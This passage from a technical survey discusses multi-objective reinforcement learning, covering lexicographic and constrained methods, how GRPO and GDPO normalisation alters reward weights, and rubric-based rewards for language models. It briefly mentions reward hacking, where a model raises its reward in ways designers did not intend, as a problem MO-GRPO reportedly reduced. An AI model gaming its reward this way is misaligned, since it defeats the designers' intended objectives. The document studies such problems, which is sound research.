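Tercan and Prabhu's remedy is to adjust the policy directly instead of learning a value for each action. Training works on the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If the change that would improve it most would also worsen an objective that has already reached its threshold, the algorithm adjusts the change so that it harms neither. The method was tested in two small mazes where thresholded Q-learning fails. In one, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy with a 90% success rate.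 In the other, where the agent had to reach a goal, only 4 of 10 did.

The guarantee that higher-priority objectives never get worse requires small enough steps and smooth, concave objectives, shaped like a single rounded hill. The return of a neural network's policy generally doesn't have this shape.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *LPPG-RL* that earlier methods need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. At each update, their algorithm takes the step that most improves the lowest-priority objective and changes it as little as possible so that it doesn't worsen any higher-priority one. For example, suppose safety ranks above speed and a policy has two adjustable parameters. The step that most improves safety is (1, 0), and the one that most improves speed is (−1, 2). The speed step would reduce safety, so the algorithm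 uses (0, 2) instead.

This protects safety only approximately. Tercan and Prabhu had pointed out that a change that initially has no effect on an objective can still reduce it over a step of any real size. They therefore turn the change further towards the higher-ranked objective. Qiu and colleagues' convergence theorem limits the step size in proportion to how much the change improves each objective. When speed conflicts with safety, as in the example, the improvement in safety is zero, so the theorem as stated allows no step.

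Their algorithm beat Tercan and Prabhu's method and one of Skalse and colleagues' methods on versions of a two-dimensional navigation task. To keep higher-ranked objectives from getting stuck, it randomly chooses how many of the top objectives to work on at each update. Calculating the change for each update was up to 20 times faster than with general-purpose software.

### Maximising speed under a limit on collisions

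A constrained Markov decision process has one objective to maximise and a limit on each of the others. For the robot, with D for expected deliveries and C for expected collisions per shift, the problem is to maximise D subject to C ≤ 0.005. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty, with a weight λ called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L = D - \lambda\,(C - 0.005)$$

For any fixed λ, this is the familiar score, deliveries minus K times collisions, plus a constant. The multiplier is therefore an exchange rate, but nobody has to choose it. Training adjusts it after each round:

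$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - 0.005)\big)$$

where η is a step size. If the robot exceeds the limit, λ rises and collisions cost more. If the robot stays below the limit, λ falls and speed counts for more. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most widely used method for such problems.

Suppose λ starts at 1,000, the step size η is 100,000 and each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ. Brisk is best at first. It exceeds the limit by 0.005 collisions per shift, so λ rises by 500 a round until it reaches 3,500. Cautious is then best, and it is 0.004 below the limit, so λ falls by 400 to 3,100 and Brisk is best again. From then on, λ moves between 3,000 and 3,800 in a cycle of nine rounds, five with Cautious and four with Brisk. A smaller step size would keep λ closer to 3,333,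 where the two policies tie.

Steady is the best single policy for this limit, with 70 deliveries at exactly 0.005 collisions, but no value of λ selects it. Running Brisk on a random 44% of shifts and Cautious on the rest also averages 0.005 collisions, with 73.3 deliveries. The nine-round cycle produces the same averages.

### When training doesn't settle on a policy

If the designers stop training and keep the latest policy, they get either Cautious, which makes 13 fewer deliveries than the limit allows, or Brisk, which has twice the permitted collisions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is common. Its simplest example is an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. The agent can meet both requirements by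 choosing at random between its two moves each time. But with fixed weights, the best policy either stays in one place forever or neglects a requirement, unless all the weights are equal, in which case every policy scores the same.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that the multiplier method is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy with unlimited data, because these problems have no duality gap. No duality gap means that the lowest optimal value of the penalised problem, across all values of λ, equals the best value of the constrained problem. This is true for the robot, since at λ = 3,333 both Cautious and Brisk have L = 73.3. But knowing the best achievable number of deliveries doesn't provide a policy that achieves it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make this point in general, and their example contradicts the claim that the method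 is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy.

They propose to keep updating the multiplier after training and to feed it to the policy as an extra input, so that the agent switches behaviour as it falls behind on a requirement or gets ahead. They prove that the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement and come close to the best possible result, provided that some policy exceeds all the requirements, the rewards are bounded and the measurements are unbiased. In a test where the agent had to monitor four regions, each for a set share of the time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

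Collisions are harder to handle because they are so rare. If the warehouse updated λ after every shift with a step size of 100,000, a shift without a collision would lower λ by 500, and a shift with one would raise it by 99,500. Starting from 3,300, a single collision would leave the robot parked for the next 86 shifts. A much smaller step size would prevent this, but the robot would take much longer to respond if conditions became more dangerous.

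Mixing trained policies is simpler, because the warehouse can draw one policy at the start of each shift. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that under mild conditions, a single randomised policy has the same long-run behaviour as the mixture, but a designer can't find it by averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state. A robot that switched between brisk and cautious driving within a shift might behave quite differently from either policy.

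Other researchers try to stop the oscillation itself. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard multiplier method ended on a policy that broke the limit. An existing method for damping the multiplier removed nearly all the oscillation but ended far from the best policy, while the paper's two new methods came close to it.

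*ReLOAD* (2023) explains that oscillation mostly affects intermediate limits because, at an extreme limit, one objective dominates and the problem becomes an ordinary single-objective one. For the robot, a limit of 0.1 or more lets it drive Fast with no penalty, while a limit of zero raises λ past 60,000 and the robot parks. But if no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising for as long as training continues.

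The robot also breaks the limit during training, while λ is still too low. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, avoid this by training only on recorded data. Their method first reduces the safety cost, then raises the reward while a multiplier keeps the cost under a set limit. They call the method lexicographic, but it's closer to a thresholded order, because reducing the cost further no longer takes priority once it is below the limit. They report fewer violations and better performance than constrained methods on benchmark tasks in robotics and driving. Benchmark results don't show how well the method would work on a machine in service, where conditions may differ from the recorded data.

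### What changes when the limit is an average

The limit of 0.005 applies to the average over all shifts. If the warehouse is closed on half of all days and the robot stays parked on those days, it can drive Brisk on every open day, at 0.01 collisions per shift, and still average 0.005. If the warehouse opened every day, the robot could drive Brisk on only 44% of days. The risk to someone working on an open day therefore depends on how often the warehouse is closed.

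Shakerinava and colleagues write that, in general, the best policy for a constrained problem may depend on how likely each starting state is and may have to choose actions at random. A finite problem with discounting has neither drawback when it uses a weighted sum or a strict order instead of a constraint.

They trace the difference to the axioms for choice under uncertainty. A strict order violates only continuity, but a limit also violates independence, the axiom about mixing two options with the same third one. Under the limit of 0.005, Cautious is acceptable and Brisk isn't. If we mix each equally with Parked, both mixtures are acceptable, and the one with Brisk is better because it averages 45 deliveries instead of 30.

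An average can also hide where the risk falls, because all the permitted collisions could happen at one crossing. If the manager wants every crossing to be safe, she needs a limit for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a single multiplier is poorly suited to limits that must hold in every state.

### What stakeholders have to state

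Stakeholders can state an order, an acceptable level of collisions or an exchange rate. The table compares the results in the warehouse.

| Statement | Result | Collisions per shift | Deliveries per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety before speed" | Parked | 0 | 0 |
| "Safety before speed", with a slack of 0.001 | Cautious | 0.001 | 60 |
| "At most 0.005 collisions per shift", one policy | Steady | 0.005 | 70 |
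| "At most 0.005 collisions per shift", mixing allowed | 44% Brisk, 56% Cautious | 0.005 | 73.3 |
| "A collision is worth 1,000 deliveries" | Brisk | 0.01 | 90 |

A level is probably the easiest number to obtain when designers have something to compare it with, such as a legal limit or the accident rate of human drivers. An order is more useful when nobody knows what level is achievable. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer their approach, because a designer can ask for the safest possible policy without knowing how safe that is.

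Stakeholders who set a limit can also check the trade-off it implies. Any limit between 0.001 and 0.01 collisions per shift gives a multiplier of about 3,333, so a designer can tell them that it treats one collision as equal to about 3,333 deliveries. The operations manager who valued a collision at 200 deliveries would find the limit too strict, and the safety officer who said 50,000 would find it too loose.

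Levels and rates also respond differently when the technology improves. Suppose better sensors cut every policy's collisions to a tenth. At a rate of 3,333, the robot now always drives Brisk, with 0.001 collisions and 90 deliveries per shift. Under the limit of 0.005, it drives Fast on 44% of shifts and Brisk on the rest, which raises deliveries to 94.4. Collisions stay at 0.005 per shift, so the sensors don't make the robot safer until someone lowers the limit.

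## How the training algorithm changes the effective weights

Many training algorithms rescale the reward before learning from it, which can change how much each objective counts. A designer can therefore get the units, ranges and exchange rate right and still train a policy that makes a different trade-off from the one intended. Most of the research on this problem concerns language models, where designers often add up several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer.

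### Learning from a group of attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, compares several attempts at the same task. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, called rollouts, and each rollout j earns a total reward R_j, which can be a weighted sum. The algorithm then calculates each rollout's advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

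Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. If four answers earn 0, 0, 1 and 1, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates at a similar size whether the rewards are far apart or close together. With a single objective, this means the designer doesn't have to find a good scale for the reward, but with several objectives, it can remove the effect of the weights.

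### How a weight cancels

Suppose the reward is w₁ times correctness plus w₂ times a score for brevity, and every answer in the group is correct. Correctness then adds the same amount to every total and disappears when the mean is subtracted. What remains is

$$A_j = \frac{w_2\,\big(r_{2j} - \text{mean}(r_2)\big)}{w_2\,\text{std}(r_2)} = \frac{r_{2j} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

The weight w₂ has cancelled, so a weight of 0.01 on brevity produces the same update as a weight of 100.

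GRPO divides every total reward in a group by the same number, so if both objectives vary within the group, the ratio of their weights is preserved there. The ratio can still be lost across groups. Suppose a model trains on two questions, with a weight of 10 on correctness and 1 on brevity. Its answers to the first question differ only in correctness, and its answers to the second differ only in brevity. GRPO scales both groups to the same spread, so the 10 to 1 ratio has no effect, and training pushes as hard for shorter answers to the second question as for correct answers to the first.

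*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a different problem, in which GRPO gives the most influence to whichever reward varies most. It proposes rescaling each reward by its variance, and reports that this prevented reward hacking (raising the reward in ways the designers didn't intend) in tests on translation and instruction following. Whether this influence is a fault depends on how the weights were chosen. If a designer chose them without considering units, rescaling corrects an unintended imbalance. But if one collision really is worth 600 deliveries, a group with large differences in collisions should mostly teach the robot about collisions, and rescaling would undo a deliberate choice.

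### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a remedy that they call group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each objective and applies the weights afterwards:

$$A_j = w_1 \frac{r_{1j} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2 \frac{r_{2j} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

It then rescales these sums over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many questions, so that adding more objectives doesn't make the updates larger.

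Their main example has two rollouts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns neither reward, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. GDPO gives ±0.71 when the second rollout earns one reward and ±1.41 when it earns both, so earning both produces a stronger signal.

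In a second example, with three rollouts, one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's are zero too, because each reward is 1 minus the other and their separate advantages cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here.

For the two questions, GDPO preserves the weights. The advantages for correctness are ten times those for brevity, and rescaling the batch multiplies both by the same factor. Under GDPO, a weight cancels only if a single objective varies in the entire batch. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) works out that case. If M of the B groups in a batch vary, the advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by √(B/M), whatever the weight. When only a quarter of the groups vary, they are twice GRPO's.

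### Weights per standard deviation

Under GDPO, a weight no longer applies to one correct answer or one short answer. It applies to one standard deviation of each, measured within the group. The effective exchange rate is

$$\frac{w_1/\text{std}(r_1)}{w_2/\text{std}(r_2)}$$

The effective weight here depends on a scale, just as the weight on a rescaled objective depended on that objective's range, but this scale differs between questions and changes during training.

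Suppose correctness and brevity both have a weight of 1, and the algorithm divides each reward by its standard deviation within a group of answers. If half the answers are correct and half are short enough, being correct counts as much as being short. Once 90% are short enough, the standard deviation for brevity falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and being correct counts only 0.6 times as much as being short. Brevity now counts for more per answer because the model has nearly mastered it, even though no stakeholder asked for that change.

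Under GDPO, two answers with the same weighted total can also get different advantages. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are wrong but short, and the last is wrong and too long. With equal weights, the first three each earn a total of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO's advantages before the batch step are 0.73 for the correct answer and 0.42 for each of the short ones, because correctness was rarer in this group. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that equal totals need not lead to equal advantages and describes this as a benefit because the algorithm keeps information about each reward. It also means that training doesn't follow an exchange rate that someone deliberately set through the weights.

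When answers score almost the same on an objective, dividing by the tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO, questions with little variation in reward produce disproportionately noisy updates. Normalising each objective separately could extend this problem to individual objectives, because an objective on which the answers hardly differ still gets its full weight.

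One setting can determine which of the two methods is used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to switch on GDPO in TRL, a software library for training language models, by choosing "normalize_then_sum". Its example gives correctness a weight of 1.0 and format a weight of 0.5. The same weights have a different effect without this option, so a record of them is incomplete unless it includes the setting.

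A designer can also measure each reward's spread once, before training. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used one reward for covering the right topics and another for length. They measured each reward's standard deviation on about 5% of the training data, set each weight to 1 divided by that figure, and doubled the topic weight because topics were the priority. If the standard deviations were 0.05 for topics and 0.2 for length, "twice as important" would become a ratio of 8 to 1 per unit of reward. The ratio then stays fixed, so people can inspect it. But they still used GRPO on the weighted sum, so a weight could cancel within a group. They also tuned the factor of 2 to get good results, so it doesn't purely reflect priority.

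### Replications and criticism of GDPO

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must call the right software functions in the right format. The table shows averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The third method subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
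| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |

In theory, leaving out the division is the most faithful option, since every group then uses the relative weights that the designer set. Here, though, the model trained without it never learned the format, possibly because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so a faithful sum gave format little influence. This result doesn't show that the division is always needed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* found that the division distorted the balance between answers in its experiments, and left it out.

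An independent test in *Two is better than one* (2026) supports GDPO. The test varied only how the rewards were combined. With separate normalisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 73.0% on a set of school mathematics problems and held its peak, whereas with the plain sum it peaked early and then declined.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the opposite result. None of its four GDPO variants beat a single summed reward in which the secondary terms counted only when the answer was correct. According to its logs, the plain version with five rewards diluted the correctness signal. One variant ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable, so these were not clean tests. Dilution is still a plausible risk, because five equally weighted objectives each have the same influence per standard deviation, even if some of them are trivial.

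Dilution matters more when one of the objectives is safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as just one of five normalised rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting objectives can still interfere with each other's updates. Both papers propose rival methods, so their criticisms may not be impartial, but neither criticism depends on experimental results. A designer who gives safety a weight of 1 alongside four other objectives should expect it to count as one of five.

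### Halving a weight with little effect

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a reward's weight changes the model's priorities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model that reasons at length before answering, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point. A response of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) earned a length reward, weighted at 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Training lasted 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per group.

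They also tried a conditional version, in which a short response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit. Before this training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of responses were over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
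|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit. Overruns clearly increased only at 0.25, where more than 95% of responses still stayed within the limit.

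Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty. A model can learn to write shorter answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems, so it earns the length reward first, regardless of the weights. This fits their training curves, in which a smaller model trained with either algorithm reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness fell.

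The weighted sum itself offers another explanation. Suppose a short response has a chance p_short of being correct and a long one has a chance p_long. With a length weight of w, the short response earns p_short + w on average and the long one earns p_long. Writing more pays only if

$$p_{\text{long}} - p_{\text{short}} > w$$

At a length weight of 1, extra length can never increase the expected reward. At 0.5, it does so only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25, by more than 25. Few questions are likely to meet the 50-point threshold, so even a perfect optimiser might show little change until the weight is quite small. A designer who halves the length weight to put correctness first still rewards brevity as much as a 50-point gain in accuracy. The experiment can't separate this effect from the gap in difficulty.

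### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Making the length reward conditional had a much larger effect than changing its weight. At a weight of 1.0, it raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of its responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its responses exceeded the limit.

Liu and colleagues explain that the model can no longer collect the easy reward for brevity without the hard one for correctness. The condition also changes how brevity trades off against correctness. A short response now earns (1 + w) × p_short on average, where w is the weight on brevity and p_short is the chance that the short response is correct. At a weight of 1, a long response therefore earns more whenever it is more than twice as likely to be correct. If a hard problem has a 20% chance of a correct short answer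 and a 50% chance of a correct long one, the ordinary reward averages 1.2 for short and 0.5 for long. The conditional reward averages 0.4 for short and 0.5 for long, so the best length changes from short to long even though both weights are still 1.

After adding the condition, Liu and colleagues found that the model responded more predictably to the weight. For GRPO, the share of overlong responses on AIME rises steadily as the weight falls. But for GDPO, nearly all of the increase comes when the weight falls from 1.0 to 0.75, and the next two cuts hardly change the share. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the paper reports no repeat runs for this experiment, so small differences in accuracy between neighbouring weights may well be noise.

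Conditional rewards also do nothing to discourage long wrong answers, since a wrong answer of 30,000 tokens now earns the same reward as one of 300. If the stakeholders care about brevity because of computing costs, these rewards reflect only part of what they wanted.

Weights can work as intended when the objectives conflict and both are measured in fine steps. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train a model that turns recorded notes into readable music programs. They kept the weight on accuracy at 1 and varied the weight on readability. With no weight on readability, the programs came close to listing every note. Larger weights made the programs easier to read but less accurate, and the researchers settled on 0.5.

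### When more weight lowers the score

In a study of business process diagrams, giving an objective more weight sometimes worsened the results on that objective. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to draw these diagrams from written descriptions. The reward combined three scores from 0 to 1: syntax (whether the diagram follows the notation's rules), readability (whether it is simple enough to understand) and fidelity (how closely it matches a reference diagram). An unusable diagram earned −1 in most versions. The training algorithm normalised the summed reward within groups of four, as GRPO does.

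The study covered 48 configurations, with 1,552 training examples and 105 test descriptions. The table compares equal weights with versions that gave one score three times the weight of each of the others. All these models had first learned from example diagrams.

| Model | Emphasis | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Usable diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
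| Llama | Syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama | Readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama | Fidelity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen | None | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen | Syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen | Readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen | Fidelity | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

For Llama, each emphasis lowered the score it was supposed to raise. For Qwen, only the emphasis on readability worked as intended, and it lowered the syntax score. Rombach and colleagues suggest that readability is the easiest score to improve because a model can always draw a simpler diagram. They also suggest that a dominant weight makes the comparison within a group depend on one score, which may hardly differ between the group's four diagrams.

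Unusable diagrams probably reduced the weights' effect too. Before reinforcement learning, only 36 of Llama's 105 diagrams were usable. At that rate, about four in five groups of four would contain both usable and unusable diagrams. In those groups, the gap between a usable diagram at about 0.8 and an unusable one at −1 would be much larger than the differences among the usable ones, however the three scores were weighted.

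The researchers recommend equal weights as the default, but their evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. They implemented the equal-weight reward in two mathematically identical ways. On Llama, the two runs' syntax scores differed by 0.059, slightly more than the 0.052 lost by emphasising readability. When they skipped the example diagrams and trained Llama directly, the two runs had syntax scores of 0.839 and 0.664, though over different numbers of usable diagrams. In that setting, the version that emphasised fidelity beat the second equal-weight run on all three scores.

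The study also tried only one unequal ratio, 3 to 1 to 1, and generated one diagram per description. It supports the narrower conclusion that a designer can't assume tripling a weight will improve that weight's objective. It doesn't establish that equal weights are best, and equal weights wouldn't represent stakeholders who care more about one objective than another.

### Rare events

Safety often has the largest weight and the fewest events to learn from. If the warehouse robot already follows the Cautious policy, with one collision per thousand shifts, about 60% of training batches of 512 shifts contain no collisions. In those batches the collision term is the same for every shift, so a collision penalty worth 10 deliveries has the same effect as one worth 10 million.

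When a collision does occur, dividing by the standard deviation limits its effect. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) states that no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, where G is the number of rollouts in the group. For 16 rollouts, the limit is 3.87. One extreme reward also nearly erases the differences among the other rollouts' advantages.

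Suppose the robot's designers use GRPO with K = 10,000, and each group has 16 shifts, eight under Brisk and eight under Cautious. At that K, Cautious (60 deliveries and a 0.1% chance of a collision) scores higher on average than Brisk (90 deliveries and a 1% chance), so training should favour Cautious.

In the roughly 92% of groups with no collision, every Brisk shift has an advantage of +1 and every Cautious shift has −1. In a group with one Brisk collision, the shift with the collision has an advantage of −3.87, the other Brisk shifts have about +0.26 and the Cautious shifts have about +0.25. Averaged over all groups, a Brisk shift has an advantage of about +0.9, so training pushes the robot towards Brisk even if K is raised to a million.

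GDPO restores some of the safety weight's influence. With 16 shifts per group and a weight of 1 on deliveries, training pushes the robot towards Cautious on average once the safety weight exceeds about 55. With 32 shifts per group, this threshold falls to about 40, and it also changes with the robot's collision rate, so it doesn't represent a trade-off that anyone chose.

Leaving out the division makes the average push agree with the weighted sum. The designers then have to collect enough shifts for the average to be reliable, because 92% of the groups still favour Brisk and the few with collisions have to outweigh them. To get more collisions to learn from, they could simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in the warehouse. But if people step in front of the robot ten times as often in the simulator, each simulated collision has to count for a tenth as much to keep the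 same exchange rate.

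## Importance labels in rubric rewards for language models

Programs can't check the answers to many of the questions people ask language models. To train a model on such questions, designers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a label such as "essential" or "optional". A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula turns these decisions into a reward. The labels rate importance, as the warehouse stakeholders' "extreme" and "moderate" do, but each question has its own set, and a language model usually writes them.

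Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace rubric-guided reinforcement learning to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which written principles guide a model's feedback on answers. They credit *Rule Based Rewards*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2024, with showing that designers can combine rules written in ordinary language and use them directly as a reward for safety.

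### From labels to points

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, each with its own rubric. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 items per question. The OpenAI models gave every item a label and a number, but Gunjal and colleagues kept only the labels and assigned their own numbers by hand. The table shows both sets of numbers, with the label definitions for medical questions.

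| Label | Definition given to the rubric writer | Writer's number | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical fact or safety check; without it the answer is "invalid" | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 3 or 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 or 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistake or omission | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

The judge checks each item separately, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

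$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. An answer earns the points for a Pitfall item by avoiding the mistake.

The weight of Pitfall items changed most in the conversion. The rubric writer gave a Pitfall at most two-fifths the weight of an Essential item, but in the reward it has nine-tenths the weight.

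### What one Essential item is worth

All answers to a question share the same denominator, so their ranking depends only on the points in the numerator. One Important item plus one Optional item exactly make up for a missed Essential item. Two Important items or four Optional items more than make up for it, but three Optional items are worth only 0.9 points, which is not enough.

These trades can reverse the ranking of real answers. One question in the medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The two Essential items in its rubric are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. The rubric also has three Important items, one Optional item and one Pitfall, for a total of 5.3 points.

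An answer that meets every item except the recommended dose scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%. An answer that applies the formula, gives the right dose and avoids the Pitfall, but leaves out the other explanations, scores 2.9, or 55%. The first answer therefore gets the higher reward, even though the question was what dose to give and the label's definition makes an answer without the correct dose invalid.

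The three Important items and the Optional one are worth 2.4 points together, so with the other weights unchanged, an Essential item would have to be worth more than 2.4 points to reverse this order. A designer could find such limits by ranking a few sample answers, then looking for weights that reproduce the ranking.

### How the number of items changes the balance

A label's influence depends on its weight and on how many items carry it. The table shows the product of the two for the medical dataset, using the item counts that Gunjal and colleagues report.

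| Label | Items per question | Weight | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 2.4 | 1.0 | 42% |
| Important | 2.6 | 0.7 | 33% |
| Optional | 1.7 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Pitfall | 1.0 | 0.9 | 16% |

An answer could miss every Essential item in this mix and still earn 58% of the points. If the rubric writer had written twice as many Optional items, their share of the points would have risen from 9% to 17% with the same weights.

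Gunjal and colleagues asked for 7 to 20 items depending on the complexity of the question, so the rubric writer decided how finely to divide each requirement. It could have split the bicarbonate recommendation into two Essential items, one for the amount and one for the four-hour period, which would have doubled the points for getting the dose right. The warehouse designers added weight in the same way when they split safety or speed into two objectives, but here the splits can differ in each of 20,000 rubrics.

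An item's share of the reward also depends on the length of the rubric. An answer that misses an Essential item loses 19% of the reward in the bicarbonate rubric, but only about 7% in a 20-item rubric with the average mix of labels. In training, GRPO removes this difference by rescaling the rewards within each group. An item's weight also has no effect when all 16 answers get the same verdict on that item.

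Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the dataset and the model.

### Letting the judge weigh the labels

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, labels included, and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the explicit sum. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret.

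The researchers told the judge to consider all the items together and to give lower ratings to answers that violate several, but they didn't tell it how many Optional items are worth one Essential item. This makes the reward's trade-offs much harder to interpret. The judge may or may not treat a missing dose as disqualifying, and a designer can find out only by testing it on examples.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much the labels contribute. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on different versions of the rubrics and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

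| Rubrics used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Essential items only | 34.9% |
| All items, with labels | 37.2% |
| No Pitfall items | 37.2% |
| All items, without labels | 38.8% |

Training on Essential items alone gave the worst result, so the less important items were useful. But removing the labels didn't lower the score. Gunjal and colleagues describe the effects of weights and Pitfall items as minimal. One plausible reason is that good answers tend to meet many criteria at once, so different weights often produce the same ranking.

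The labels may still be useful to stakeholders, because an overall score can stay the same while a model misses more Essential items and meets more Optional ones. To measure the effect of the labels, the experiment would have to report how often each model missed an Essential item.

### Vetoes

If one mistake should make an answer worthless, a designer can make it a veto instead of giving it a weight. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. It uses the same four labels, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote its 352,938 rubric items for 50,248 examples. Half of the main reward comes from getting the final answer right, and half from the weighted share of Essential, Important and Optional items that the response meets. A response loses both halves if the judge confirms that it contains a Pitfall.

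One Pitfall therefore lowers the score of a response with the right final answer and a perfect rubric score from 1 to 0. A response with the wrong final answer that meets half the rubric by weight and avoids every Pitfall ranks higher, with a score of 0.25. The rubric writer still assigns each Pitfall −1 or −2, but the difference no longer matters because either one removes all the credit.

Missing an Essential item doesn't trigger the veto, even though Tian and colleagues define an Essential item as one without which the response is "functionally useless". A response that gets the final answer right but misses an Essential item worth a quarter of the rubric still scores 0.875. A designer who took the definitions literally would apply the veto to Essential items as well.

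A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because a wrong verdict on a Pitfall can remove the whole reward rather than one item's points, as in a weighted sum. The judge in *V-Rubrics* sees the response and the text of the criterion but not the image, so it can't tell when a Pitfall describes the image incorrectly. Tian and colleagues do protect against technical failures by not counting a failed judge call as a violation.

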